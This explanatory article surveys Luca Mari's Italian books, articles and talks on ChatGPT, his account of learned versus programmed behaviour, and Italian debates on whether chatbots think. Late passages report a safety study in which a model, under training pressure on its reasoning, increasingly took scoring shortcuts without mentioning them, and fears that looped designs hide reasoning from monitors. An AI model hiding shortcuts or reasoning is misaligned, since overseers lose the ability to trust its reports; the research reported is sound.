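# Luca Mari's Italian explanations of ChatGPT and large language models

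## What Luca Mari has published on ChatGPT, for whom, and how it was received

Luca Mari is an Italian professor of measurement science at the Università Carlo Cattaneo (LIUC) in Castellanza, near Milan. Since around the start of 2023, he has explained ChatGPT and similar systems to Italian readers, teachers, students and firms through newspaper articles, books, lectures and published conversations with the programs. He repeatedly argues that chatbots learn their behaviour instead of following written instructions as older software does, that people remain responsible for what chatbots do, and that schools now need a better answer to why anyone should learn.

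Mari came to artificial intelligence from measurement science. He was teaching measurement science and statistical data analysis, systems theory and a course called "digital thinking" when VareseNews' *Quando l'intelligenza artificiale arriva a ChatGPT che capisce molto il mondo* (2023) introduced him to local readers. The Festival dell'Economia's *Luca Mari*, a speaker's page for the economics festival in Trento, describes his research as measurement science and its relations with information technology, and lists his work on AI under public outreach. At a talk in July 2025, according to VareseNews' *“Il coso” e noi. L'intelligenza artificiale secondo Luca Mari* (2025), he said he was not a specialist in the strict sense, and had begun to speak in public because he thought the subject needed a broader view than the technological one. He places the subject halfway between "the two cultures",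 the humanistic and the scientific. The reporter added that working between the two does little for an academic career.

Mari's interest in the subject predates ChatGPT. Interviewing him for a local news site, the journalist Michele Mancino (2025, *L'intelligenza artificiale ci obbliga a ripensare chi siamo*) recalled a lecture at LIUC more than ten years earlier in which Mari spoke of an "anthropological leap". The lecture was on Industry 4.0, the digital automation of factories. Mancino also asked what an academic is for in such times. Mari answered that academics should try to be the critical conscience of society and help others tell what matters from what is merely noisy.

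Three terms come up throughout his work. A chatbot is a program that exchanges text or speech with people in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It uses a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece from what came before. A neural network is, in effect, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. VareseNews reported that the network behind the first ChatGPT had about 200 billion of them. Training sets the parameters by fitting them to examples. The network predicts how a passage continues, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. This is repeated over an enormous quantity of text. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers then turns a model that continues texts into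 one that replies to people.

### From the first interview to the articles

VareseNews published its interview with Mari on 4 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT was released. Mari said that a few weeks earlier he would not have believed he could converse with an artificial entity in this way. He had been using ChatGPT since the start of December, partly to test it and partly for real work. He found the software it wrote for him almost always correct, but he also said that ChatGPT often made mistakes.

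Much of the interview is about trust, a subject close to Mari's work as a measurement scientist. Readers of a website can judge its information by the site itself. When they use a search engine, they have to look for clues such as the page's address, and an anonymous secondary source such as Wikipedia is harder still to judge. Mari argued that ChatGPT added a fourth case because it draws on data whose context the user cannot reach at all. This was a fair description of ChatGPT in January 2023, but it fits less well now that chatbots search the web and link to pages, so that using them is partly like using a search engine.

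Articles followed quickly, most of them written with Francesco Bertolotti, a younger researcher at LIUC. Bertolotti's *Non-scientific articles* lists 23 Italian pieces on AI that he and Mari co-wrote from 2023 to 2025.

| Outlet | Main readers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Il Sole 24 Ore | General and business readers | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Varese Focus | Firms in the Varese area | 5 | 2 | 0 |
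| AI4Business | Firms adopting AI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tutto Misure | Measurement specialists | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the pair's articles in Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's main business daily, cover current news, such as Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, copyright in journalism, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting chatbots to outside tools and data. Others are short essays with titles like "ChatGPT: a tool, a colleague, or a consultant?". Alessandro Giordani, professor of logic, epistemology and philosophy of science at the Università Cattolica in Milan, co-wrote two of them, one on the step-by-step reasoning of newer chatbots and one against prejudices about chatbots.

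The two authors wrote about similar subjects for the other outlets, but from different angles. For the business magazine Varese Focus, they wrote "What ChatGPT can do for a company", which Bertolotti lists under both 2023 and 2024, as well as pieces on human responsibility and "the moral question", which are unusual topics for such a magazine. For AI4Business, they wrote about tools that generate software and about ChatGPT's ability to write about many things it has never seen. In Tutto Misure, they introduced AI systems to measurement specialists from the specialists' point of view and published a dialogue with an artificial agent on a question of metrology, the science of measurement.

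The number of joint articles fell from thirteen in 2023 to eight in 2024 and two in 2025. Mari kept writing, but moved towards education. *In dialogo con un'intelligenza artificiale* (Mari, 2025), the slides of his talk of 23 October 2025, ends with a list of five pieces in Il Sole 24 Ore on chatbots and learning, dated from 28 March to 13 October of that year. None of the five is on Bertolotti's list. Mari wrote the first with Susanna Sancassani, who directs METID, the centre for teaching methods and technology at the Politecnico di Milano.

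In 2026 this became his main public subject. *Intelligenza artificiale e formazione* (Mari, Bertolotti and colleagues, 2026), written for teachers, appeared in the February issue of the journal Nuova Secondaria. It has nine authors, including Giordani and Sancassani. On 18 November 2026 the environmental magazine GreenPlanner published *Con l'intelligenza artificiale vale ancora la pena di imparare?* (Ceresa, 2026), an interview with Mari about what to study, how and why. The magazine's summary wrongly places Mari at the Università Cattolica, which is Giordani's university.

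### The books

Il Sole 24 Ore has also published Mari's books on the subject. Mari is the main author of the first, *L'intelligenza artificiale di Dostoevskij* ("Dostoevsky's artificial intelligence"), which has contributions from Bertolotti, Giordani and Daniele Bellasio, the newspaper's deputy editor. The book's theme is responsibility, and according to the summary in VareseNews' *“L'intelligenza artificiale di Dostoevskij” alla Liuc di Castellanza* (2024), it requires no technical or mathematical skill. The summary compares the arrival of ChatGPT to meeting aliens that people have built themselves.

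All four contributors presented it at LIUC on 27 March 2024, and their views of ChatGPT differed somewhat. Mari called it a good colleague for brainstorming. VareseNews' *L'intelligenza artificiale ci fa oscillare tra paura e speranza* (2024) reports that Giordani said he would like to find unfamiliar patterns of thought in it but had not, and so was not amazed. The reporter wondered whether this was because ChatGPT draws on the same sources that scholars study. Bertolotti wanted to have three AI agents argue as Socrates, Plato and Aristotle.

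Mari and Giordani wrote the second book, *L'intelligenza artificiale di Platone. Il pensiero, i chatbot e noi* (2025), again with Bellasio's help. It is about whether chatbots that converse can also think, and its bibliographic record lists 139 pages. The fullest account of its contents is a Spanish review by the philosopher Fabio Scalese, published by Fundación Pablo VI and also titled *L'intelligenza artificiale di Platone*. He describes nine chapters and a postscript in three parts.

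Mari and Giordani open the book by retelling a myth from Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory, and the king replies that people who rely on it will let their own memory weaken. They then imagine a sequel 2,400 years later in which the god's gift is the chatbot. The technical middle part covers machine learning, neural networks, the biases that enter through data and society, and how a program can learn a language by reading, without being taught grammar. The last part is about people and includes a chapter on whether they are bound to become stupid. The book covers a lot of ground for its length, which suggests that it treats each topic briefly.

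In his review, Scalese cites the book as saying that Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B learned from five billion tokens (words or parts of words), equal to some 200 million books. That would be only 25 tokens per book. The mistake may be his or the authors', but the figures are not safe to repeat.

According to VareseNews' *Nell'auditorium Liuc “L'intelligenza artificiale di Platone”* (2025), Giordani and Mari wanted to encourage a critical understanding of chatbots rather than give definitive answers. They also used the title *L'intelligenza artificiale di Platone* for a shorter work, the journal article *L'intelligenza artificiale di Platone, un dialogo*.

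Mari's later book with Sancassani, *L'intelligenza artificiale di Pinocchio*, is part of his turn to education. Il Sole 24 Ore sold it on newsstands together with the paper, so it could reach people who would never look for a book about AI. Mari announced the book in *Human learning in the AI era*, an article he wrote for the newspaper. The article opens with the question of why people should spend time and effort on learning if artificial entities may become better than they are at handling information. Its English version is labeled "Translated by AI".

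### Conversations and talks

Mari keeps a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, which he labels as unedited, on his website. They are in English, so they are for different readers from the rest of his work, or at least for Italians who read English comfortably. Several date from August and September 2023 and use GPT-4, the strongest model OpenAI then offered to the public. In *About mistakes and biases of chatbots* (2023), Mari began by noting that people are used to digital systems that are reliable and hardly ever creative, and asked whether chatbots have given up reliability for creativity. Mari (2023) also discussed associative thinking with the program, and in *About problem solving* (2023) he began by asking it what a problem is. For *About reading a web page and variously dealing with its content* (2023), he gave it the Encyclopaedia Britannica's page on artificial intelligence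 and asked it to be ready to work on the content.

*About simulating a student-teacher relationship* (2024) is the most practical of them, because a teacher could copy its set-up with little preparation. Mari plays a third-year high school pupil, and ChatGPT gives him an oral exam on the geography of Europe. He tells it in advance to ask three questions, one at a time, that test understanding rather than memorised facts. It may respond to each answer only with "correct", "fairly well" or "wrong", and at the end it must give a grade from 0 to 10 with a short justification.

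Because Mari leaves the transcripts unedited, readers can judge the replies for themselves, which a newspaper column seldom allows. But each transcript records how GPT-4 answered one person on one occasion in 2023 or 2024, so they are poor evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

He also demonstrates ChatGPT in his talks. On 8 July 2025, the journalist Roberta Bertolini interviewed him at a free evening event in Castronno, a small town near Varese. He began by explaining that he calls a chatbot *il coso* ("the thing" or "the thingummy") to make it clear that he does not take it for a person. VareseNews reported that he then took out his phone and talked aloud with ChatGPT in front of the audience.

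A few months later he opened a conference on law and AI at LIUC, attended by the presidents of the Varese and Busto Arsizio bar associations, and ran another live experiment. According to VareseNews' *Non serve nascondersi* (2025), he told the lawyers that the current legal definition of artificial intelligence is so broad that it risks covering any software, and that "machine learning" would be a better term. His slides of 23 October 2025 are for people who work in training and education, and he released them under a licence that allows non-commercial reuse and adaptation.

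### Who covered the work

Press reaction has been warm, and most of it is local. The VareseNews reporter who covered the March 2024 book presentation called the evening deeply human and said the two-hour discussion had kept the audience riveted. In its October 2025 report on the lawyers' conference, VareseNews advised readers to go and listen if they came across one of Mari's seminars.

Mancino wrote both articles and the report from Castronno, and also conducted the interview of 6 July 2025. The Castronno report also appeared in SaronnoNews as *“Il coso” e noi. L'intelligenza artificiale secondo Luca Mari* (Mancino, 2025), and the interview also appeared in VerbanoNews. A search therefore finds coverage in several local news outlets, but most of it is by one admiring journalist. His reports are useful as a record of what Mari said and did, but they are weak evidence of how far Mari's ideas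 have spread.

Il Sole 24 Ore has a more direct interest because it published the second book. Its article *Artificial intelligence between responsibility, creativity, ethics and Plato*, by Bellasio, described the book's presentation at the Diocesan Museum in Trento, before "a room full of questions". Bellasio had worked on the book and appears in the photograph beside its two authors. His article is a good source for how the authors see the series, but not for its quality.

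Giovanni Tridente, who writes a newsletter and runs webinars on AI, devoted an issue to Mari and Sancassani's March 2025 article on pupils' motivation to learn. In *Gli effetti dei chatbot sull'apprendimento*, he found their approach convincing and singled out their call for teachers of different subjects and age groups to experiment and share the results. He also announced that Sancassani would soon be a guest in his webinar series, so he was hardly a detached judge, but his response shows that the argument reached people who work in education.

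Scalese's review of the Plato book, published by Fundación Pablo VI, is the most substantial reaction. He says he shares the book's theses, and he praises its clarity, its accessibility and its refusal of ready-made positions. He would have liked fuller treatment of social and political implications, energy use and the environment, algorithmic surveillance, social control through technology, and the inequality that bad uses of AI could widen. These are the only real reservations in this coverage, and none of the writers disputes a claim that Mari makes. None gives sales figures for the books or attendance figures for the talks either, so the size of his public can only be guessed.

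Scalese's list closely resembles a general complaint about the Italian press. In *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia*, a study for the digital-rights group Hermes Center, Carrer and Chiusi (2026) analysed 563 articles on AI printed between May and mid-August 2024 in four national newspapers, including Il Sole 24 Ore. The articles mainly portrayed AI as an unstoppable revolution, "economic, social, anthropological", from the viewpoint of people who run companies. They presented the benefits as real, with concrete examples, but treated the risks as hypothetical or as broad philosophical questions about human autonomy and creativity. They left out civil-society critics and people already harmed by AI systems.

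The study can't be read as a judgment of Mari, because Carrer and Chiusi left out supplements and anything that appeared only online, did not assess his books, and found competing views within the same newspaper. Part of its description does fit him. He too speaks of a cultural revolution and an anthropological leap, and the dangers he dwells on are philosophical, such as people who stop thinking for themselves or hand their responsibility to a machine. But he does not share the uncritical enthusiasm about AI in business. When Mancino told him that few logistics firms were using AI yet, Mari said he was not surprised, that nobody is obliged to adopt every innovation, and that technologies are worth having only where there is a real need for them.

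## Machines that learn their behaviour: how he explains what a chatbot is

Mari bases nearly everything he says about chatbots on a distinction between programmed and learned behaviour. Programmed behaviour, such as a word processor's, follows explicit instructions that people have written. Learned behaviour (*comportamento appreso*), such as a chatbot's, results from training.

The distinction leaves open whether chatbots understand anything, and Mari and colleagues set that question aside in their 2026 article for teachers. They go back to the 1955 research proposal in which John McCarthy and others coined the term "artificial intelligence". It described the problem as getting a machine to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. On that definition only behaviour counts, so the useful question is where the behaviour comes from.

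### The Ada strategy and the Alan strategy

In his slides of October 2025, Mari starts by observing that, for the first time in history, people can have sophisticated verbal exchanges with something that is not human. To explain how this became possible, he names two strategies after two English pioneers of computing.

The "Ada strategy" is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She warned readers not to exaggerate the machine's powers, because it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" but could not originate anything. (The slides date this to 1842, the year of the French article she was translating, but her notes appeared in 1843.) Mari sees in her remark the principle of ordinary programming, that if people know how to do something and can put it into instructions, a machine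 can do it for them.

The "Alan strategy" comes from Alan Turing. In 1950 he asked why programmers should try to imitate an adult mind when they could write a program that imitates a child's and then educate it. For Mari this is the principle of machine learning.

The pairing is memorable and mostly fair, but Lovelace was stating a limit rather than recommending a method, and her remark still partly applies to machine learning. People know how to order a computer, in ordinary code, to compare a prediction with the right answer and adjust some numbers, but they do not know how to order the behaviour that results. Programmers did try to write intelligent behaviour directly, most famously in expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists. Mari told Mancino in July 2025 that these systems have fallen out of use.

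### From the typewriter to the chatbot

In their February 2026 article, Mari and colleagues place the same contrast in a longer history of tools. They describe three stages, over which knowing how to use a tool becomes increasingly separate from knowing how it works.

A person can understand a typewriter by studying its physical structure, and repair it by finding the fault there. A word processor runs on a generic machine that also works as a calculator, a fax and a stereo, so taking the computer apart would not explain how the program handles footnotes. But somebody designed the program, and a person can read its source code and correct a bug. A chatbot is also software, so its hardware explains little. Reading its code explains little too, because its answer to a question about Greek grammar depends on what happened in training and isn't set out in any passage of the code.

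The authors add that typewriters and word processors can be understood only "in principle", since some programs run to tens of millions of lines. One could object that if nobody can keep such a program in mind, a chatbot might just be a more complicated program and not a new stage. The authors do not address this objection. The best reply is probably that the difference lies more in where the behaviour came from than in how complicated it is. Somebody wrote each line of the large program for a purpose, which other programmers can often work out, whereas nobody chose the value of a particular parameter in a neural network for a reason.

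In practice, the third stage is mixed with the second. Chatbots in 2026 come with ordinary software that searches the web or opens files, and when that software fails, a programmer can still look for a bug.

The article's most useful example is translation from English into Italian. Nobody knows a general algorithm, a complete step-by-step procedure, for doing it. The verb "get", which the article does not use as an example, shows why. "I got a letter" calls for *ricevere*, "I got tired" for *stancarsi* and "I got the joke" for *capire*. A programmer could write a rule for each case, go on to "get over" and "get by", and still be adding exceptions years later. Bilingual people choose the right verb without being able to state a complete rule that the programmer could use.

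Unsurprisingly, then, programmed systems fell well short of what people had promised. Systems that learned from large numbers of texts instead of from grammars often translate very well. Mari and his co-authors call this learning "by exposure". People built the software to learn to solve problems, and it solves the problem of "get" only because it has learned to.

### A function with adjustable numbers

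In a footnote, Mari and colleagues describe a neural network as a complex function, meaning a rule that turns an input into an output. Programmers write the form of the function, and training sets the values of its parameters.

A toy example, which is not Mari's, shows the division of labour. Suppose a program has to predict taxi fares. The programmer decides only that the fare will be *a* × distance + *b*, and starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The training examples are three real journeys: 2 km for €7, 5 km for €13 and 8 km for €19.

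At first the program predicts €2, €5 and €8, which are too low by €5, €8 and €11. An automatic procedure multiplies each error by the distance, averages the results to get 46, and adds a hundredth of that to *a*. It also averages the errors, which gives 8, and adds a hundredth of that to *b*. Now *a* is 1.46 and *b* is 0.08, and every prediction is closer. After a few thousand repetitions, *a* settles at 2 and *b* at 3.

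| Journey | Real fare | Prediction at the start | After one adjustment | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | €7 | €2 | €3.00 | €7 |
| 5 km | €13 | €5 | €7.38 | €13 |
| 8 km | €19 | €8 | €11.76 | €19 |

The trained program predicts €23 for a 10 km journey, which was not among its examples, although nobody typed in the rule "three euros to start and two per kilometre". Given fares from another city, where the same three journeys cost €8, €17 and €26, the same code ends up with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 and predicts €32.

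With two parameters, a person can look at the result and recover the rule. With the billions of parameters in a chatbot, nobody can.

When VareseNews asked Mari in January 2023 how he would define ChatGPT, he talked mostly about how differently it learns from people. He said that children keep asking "why?" because people can store only a limited amount of data and need a few general rules, often about causes and effects. Neural networks instead learn from masses of data, which makes them "cognitively alien". He added that this also means nobody knows exactly how ChatGPT works.

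### Identical twins at different schools

In July 2025 Mari told Mancino that calling ChatGPT "an algorithm" or "a neural network" is like describing a person only by the structure of their brain. When Mancino asked whether training therefore matters more than architecture, Mari agreed. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot all use the Transformer, the network design that Google introduced in 2017, so the differences between them come from the data, educational aims and ethical criteria used in training. He compared them to identical twins who will be very different people after twenty years because only one of them gets a good education.

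The twins analogy fits a little awkwardly with the alien learner of 2023, because schoolchildren learn largely from explanations. It still works as an account of where differences come from, since the taxi program learned different fares in two cities while running identical code.

The analogy does not show, however, that training matters more than architecture. A design that all chatbots share cannot explain how they differ, but it may still be why any of them work. Design also limits what training can achieve. A cat sent to the twins' school would not learn to read. No set of examples could teach the taxi program that a city caps its fares at €40, because its formula can only produce straight lines.

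An informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team supports the narrower point. The researchers took a Gemini model that had gone through only pretraining, the first stage, in which a network learns from a huge body of text, and trained it on Google's usual collection of example answers. They concluded that these two stages together cause most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, and that later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, do not. The result surprised them, and they warned against assuming that it holds for other companies' models. In Mari's terms, they found which school years mattered. Their result doesn't show that schooling matters more than the brain, because they compared stages of training and not model designs.

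The design of language models was in the news again in September 2026. In the blog post *Astra*, Reece (2026) passed on a report that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, uses "recurrent depth", also known as a looped transformer. This kind of network passes information through the same block several times, so more of the reasoning happens internally and less in written English that people can inspect. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reported fears that this was a dangerous step towards opaque reasoning.

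If those fears were right, a change of design would have altered something important about chatbots. Raschka (2026) examined the question at length in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. According to the introduction to a Chinese translation, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, he thinks Astra writes out less reasoning because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, not because of the loop. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor, but Raschka found no evidence that the design is responsible.

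A looped transformer is still a Transformer, so Mari's description of the field remains accurate. By February 2026 he and his co-authors had also become more careful, writing that all current chatbots share the design "with few and for now not relevant exceptions".

### Mistakes as the price of creativity

When a chatbot gets something wrong, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. Mari presents such errors as a side effect of the way chatbots work rather than as ordinary malfunctions. In questions he put to GPT-4 in August 2023, he suggested that anyone who wants some creativity must accept that mistakes become more likely, and he later called the connection "seemingly unavoidable".

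In the conversation, ChatGPT distinguished mistakes from biases at Mari's request. Its example of a mistake was naming Berlin as the capital of France. A bias is a consistent slant, such as always portraying a group in a stereotyped way. Mari then asked it to comment on the claim that a chatbot's biases come entirely from its training data. ChatGPT replied that this was too simple and listed other sources, including the design of the network, user feedback and the objective function, which is the measure of success that training is meant to improve.

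Mari found the list a bit technical for some readers and asked for an easy example of an objective function. ChatGPT described a child who has to sort apples by quality and is told to pick the reddest. The child follows the instruction and brings back red apples with bruises.

In his last challenge, Mari said that if society really does treat groups differently, then data that record the differences are faithful to it and in that sense unbiased. Perhaps people cannot ask chatbots to be "more just" than the society that produces them. He introduced this as something that "someone says" and did not commit himself to it. ChatGPT replied that a faithful record can still reinforce an injustice, for example when a company uses it to choose whom to hire.

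The conversation is better as a lesson than as evidence, because GPT-4 accepted the trade-off between creativity and reliability as soon as Mari proposed it, and neither offered a measurement. Later research suggests that many mistakes have another cause, which is that models fail to recall facts they have stored. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts they can't directly recall*, reported on experiments by Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli university. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall a third without extra reasoning. When the models reasoned for longer, they recovered up to 65% of the facts they had missed.

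### Why a chatbot's account of itself does not satisfy people

Nobody can read a rule from billions of parameters, so people may ask the chatbot why it gave an answer. It will reply with something in the form of an explanation, and it will also answer if they ask how far it trusts its own information or which of its answers was the hardest. Mari and colleagues observe that people tend not to regard these replies as genuine explanations, though they would accept the same replies from a person.

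The paper traces this to a difference between two kinds of answer to "why?", drawing on the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel. A purposive explanation cites aims and intentions, as in "she opened the window because she wanted some air". A law-based explanation derives an event from general laws and conditions, as in "the water froze because the temperature had dropped below zero".

Mari and his co-authors suggest that one could read the history of science as the gradual replacement of explanations based on purpose by explanations based on laws. People once explained thunder as a sign of Zeus's anger. Now they take measurements and apply mathematical models, which forecast storms better than consulting an oracle.

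The replacement is far from complete for human behaviour, and it may never be. Teachers who wonder why some students do badly do not expect to find the answer in brain scans. The authors cite the American philosopher Daniel Dennett and his "intentional stance", the practice of explaining and predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. Dennett accepts that people might be described in purely physical terms, but holds that explaining their actions by their purposes works much better.

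If people take a chatbot to have no intentions, as they do with thunder, they will reject a purposive explanation of its behaviour, though one is easy to get, and look for a law-based one. But the network is so complex that a law-based explanation is hard to obtain and hard to interpret. The paper leaves open whether society will come to accept purposive explanations of chatbots, or some new kind that resembles them. It also suggests calling the present refusal "segregation bias", after a story by Isaac Asimov, which seems to reflect a suspicion that the refusal involves some prejudice.

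Dennett fits this argument less well than Nagel does. Dennett's intentional stance is worth adopting whenever it helps to predict a thing's behaviour, even if nobody has established that the thing really has intentions. Supposing that a chatbot "is trying to please the user" often helps to predict its replies, whereas supposing that Zeus is angry doesn't help to predict storms. Someone could therefore explain a chatbot's behaviour in terms of purposes and still distrust the chatbot's own explanation of it.

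In January 2023 Mari had been more dismissive of looking for causes. He told VareseNews that ChatGPT answers as it does "for statistical reasons" and that it makes little sense to investigate them. Doing so, he said, would be like a person offering a brain scan when asked to justify a statement. That is a fair point about conversation, where a scan would not help. It has not held up well as a view of research, although he did call explainable AI an open problem in the same interview.

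Researchers have since found some causes of chatbot behaviour. The DeepMind team traced a class of Gemini's behaviour to particular stages of training. The Technion experiments separated two kinds of wrong answer that look alike to a user. If a fact is missing from the model, the remedy is more data or a search, but if the model has forgotten it, more time to reason may be enough. Both results concern patterns across many answers, so they do not explain why a chatbot chose particular words in one reply, which was Mari's case. The science of whether AI systems reason as they appear to was still "far from settled" in July 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

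Another, plainer reason to distrust a chatbot's account of itself is that it may leave out what the model did. The evidence comes from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Google examined a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, as the child with the bruised apples did.

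During the run, the model's use of words connected with shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions.

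This was a small run, and Google did not use it for any released model. It also concerned notes that the model made before answering, whereas Mari's example is a question that the user asks afterwards. But it adds a point that his argument lacks, which is that a model learns how truthfully to describe its own behaviour. At the start the model mentioned almost nine shortcuts in ten, and training then made its notes less informative. Researchers can measure this truthfulness without first deciding whether the model has intentions.

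## Whether chatbots think, and who is responsible for what they do

When Mari first described ChatGPT to VareseNews in January 2023, he asked permission to use words that people normally keep for sentient beings. He said it was "as if" ChatGPT understood a great deal, because it gave relevant replies, picked up allusions to what had come earlier and could offer examples. He has since phrased this differently, but his view has not changed much.

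In the same year, he and Francesco Bertolotti published an article in AI4Business that Bertolotti lists in English as "ChatGPT can write about many things but has never seen them". The title suited the ChatGPT of early 2023, which accepted only text, but it suits current chatbots less well because they also accept pictures.

By 2025 Mari sounded bolder, saying at the presentation of the Plato book in Trento that chatbots now "choose logical paths" and think before they speak, as parents and teachers tell children to. Bellasio, who reported the remark, added that chatbots can explain how they arrived at an answer. Mari was presumably talking about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply.

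In July of that year, at the Castronno evening where he talked to ChatGPT on his phone, he was more guarded. VareseNews reported that he called this a verbal exchange rather than a true conversation, because nobody knows whether ChatGPT understands or has intentions. He said that even a verbal exchange was enough to raise important questions. In October he told the lawyers at LIUC that whether machines think mattered little compared with "the behaviour they exhibit", according to VareseNews.

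These remarks are compatible if "thinking before speaking" describes only what a reasoning model does. But the Castronno remark doesn't establish that an exchange with ChatGPT isn't a true conversation. If nobody knows whether ChatGPT understands, nobody knows whether the exchange is a true conversation. Mari also calls chatbots "conversation machines" and publishes his "conversations" with them, so he does not keep to the distinction himself.

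### Critics who see only plausible text

Other Italian academics firmly deny that chatbots think. *Sono solo parole* ("They are only words"), by Caselli, Lieto and colleagues, aims to explain ChatGPT's inner workings and was written when GPT-4 was new. Its example is the sentence *Il gatto rincorse il topo e se lo mangiò* ("The cat chased the mouse and ate it"). To process *lo* ("it"), a Transformer calculates how relevant every other word in the sentence is. It gives *topo* (mouse) more weight than *gatto* (cat), then combines the numbers that represent the words in proportion to their weights. The resulting numbers for *lo* carry information about the mouse, which explains how the model can continue the story correctly even if it hasn't pictured a mouse.

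Caselli and colleagues accept that such models can handle simple reasoning tasks but insist that the models have not acquired the ability to reason. They say the models only reproduce output that would have required reasoning if a human had produced it. They call everything ChatGPT writes "invented", even though it may be true for reasons of probability.

Their description of reasoning is very close to the 1955 definition of artificial intelligence that Mari and his co-authors adopt, which also looks only at behaviour. The two groups therefore agree on much of what chatbots do, but disagree about whether anything important is missing. The word "invented" is a useful warning to a beginner, but it covers both a correct date and a fictitious court ruling. The experiments by Google Research and the Technion found that recent models had stored nearly all the facts tested, which suggests that true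 answers are often more than lucky guesses.

Santangelo, Sissa and Borghi (2025) argue in *Critica di Chatgpt* that believing a machine thinks can lead people to trust it too much and give up their own critical judgement. It can also persuade them that a computer could replace people entirely in many kinds of work, or that they should sacrifice their privacy to help the technology develop. Santangelo, Sissa and Borghi trace the belief to an old human tendency to animism, and cite David Hume, who wrote in 1757 about how readily people transfer their own qualities to objects. If they are right, the question of whether chatbots think matters more than Mari suggested to the lawyers.

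Santangelo and colleagues developed their book from discussions on the mailing list of the Nexa Center for Internet and Society at the Politecnico di Torino. In May 2026, members of the same list argued over an open letter calling for a "realistic vision" of AI. Its promoters, including the computer scientist Enrico Nardelli, wrote that when chatbots seem to reason, they are combining patterns learned from data. They also wrote that when chatbots seem to know something, they are producing whatever statistically best fits the context, without direct access to the world or any independent way to check what they say.

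Giuseppe Attardi and Guido Vetere both refused to sign and explained why in the thread *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026). Attardi objected that nobody knows what understanding "in the human sense" is, so saying that a system lacks it means little. He also argued that the question is irrelevant, because what matters is whether the system can do the tasks people give it.

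Vetere replied to the point about access to the world by saying that current chatbots no longer just predict the next word, because they run inside software that lets them use tools, work in repeated cycles and evaluate the context. He added that most human knowledge also comes from texts, and asked whether people know that the earth is not flat because they have seen it or because they have done the experiments. One of the letter's promoters answered that a description in words may be enough in mathematics, but that in the rest of science the final test is always reality.

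Mari took no part in the exchange, but what he told the lawyers is nearly identical to Attardi's second objection. He had also published "Against prejudices about chatbots" with Bertolotti and Giordani in Il Sole 24 Ore in 2025, and the title suggests which side he sympathizes with.

Judging a chatbot only by its behaviour works well when people can check the result. A reader who knows both languages can judge a translation without deciding whether the translator understood the text. The approach works less well for a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug and cannot check the answer. Proof that the chatbot understood the question would not help the patient much, since people who understand a question also make mistakes. A record of how often the chatbot is wrong about drugs would help more. Such a record is evidence about behaviour, so Mari's approach can handle this case too, provided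 the evidence includes the failures.

### "Il coso", the colleague and the anthropological leap

Mari calls a chatbot *il coso* ("the thing") to guard against animism. He was using the name by November 2024, when he opened a journalism festival in Varese and called chatbots *cosi* throughout a long panel discussion. VareseNews' report, *L'intelligenza artificiale in redazione* (2024), connects the word with the danger of treating something that is not human as human.

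In Castronno he said that the precaution matters more for the young because children can no longer take for granted the difference between living and artificial things, which adults may find too obvious to mention. He added that children form their identity partly by comparing themselves with the *cosi*. The theologian Paolo Benanti takes a gentler view of the habit that Mari wants to discourage. In *La linea invalicabile che separa la macchina dall'essere umano*, Benanti (2026) retells the story of a little girl who makes sure every morning that her blanket will not feel lonely, and he calls this the beginning of empathy, not a mistake.

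The name *il coso* ("the thingummy") is funny and memorable. The case for it is weaker than Mari suggests, because Italians also say *coso* for a man whose name they have forgotten. The name also seems to clash with his March 2024 description of ChatGPT as a good colleague for brainstorming, since people do not usually refer to colleagues that way.

Calling ChatGPT a *coso* ("thing") means denying that it is a person, while calling it a colleague for brainstorming describes a use for it, so the two expressions conflict less than they seem to. Brainstorming with a *coso* is unusually safe because participants offer ideas without having to defend them, and somebody else decides which to keep. In most other work, a colleague is someone who can promise to finish a job on time and apologise for failing to. When chatbots do whole jobs by themselves, as AI agents now do, calling them colleagues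 begins to suggest that they share the blame if the work goes wrong.

Mari's phrase "anthropological leap" shows most clearly why he thinks chatbots matter so much. He first used it in his lecture on Industry 4.0, to describe a combination of technologies. In 2025 he told Mancino that AI was a qualitative change that affects people's identity and how they know, communicate and learn. Mancino had also asked whether the leap was now complete, but Mari did not answer that part.

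In Castronno the phrase had a narrower meaning. The leap is that something other than a human being now uses speech, the *logos* that philosophers have long taken as the mark of humanity. Talking to ChatGPT aloud was meant to let the audience experience this, and Mari stressed that the demonstration was not technical. He also mentioned Descartes, who thought in the seventeenth century that a machine could never talk sense and proposed conversation as a sure way to tell people from machines.

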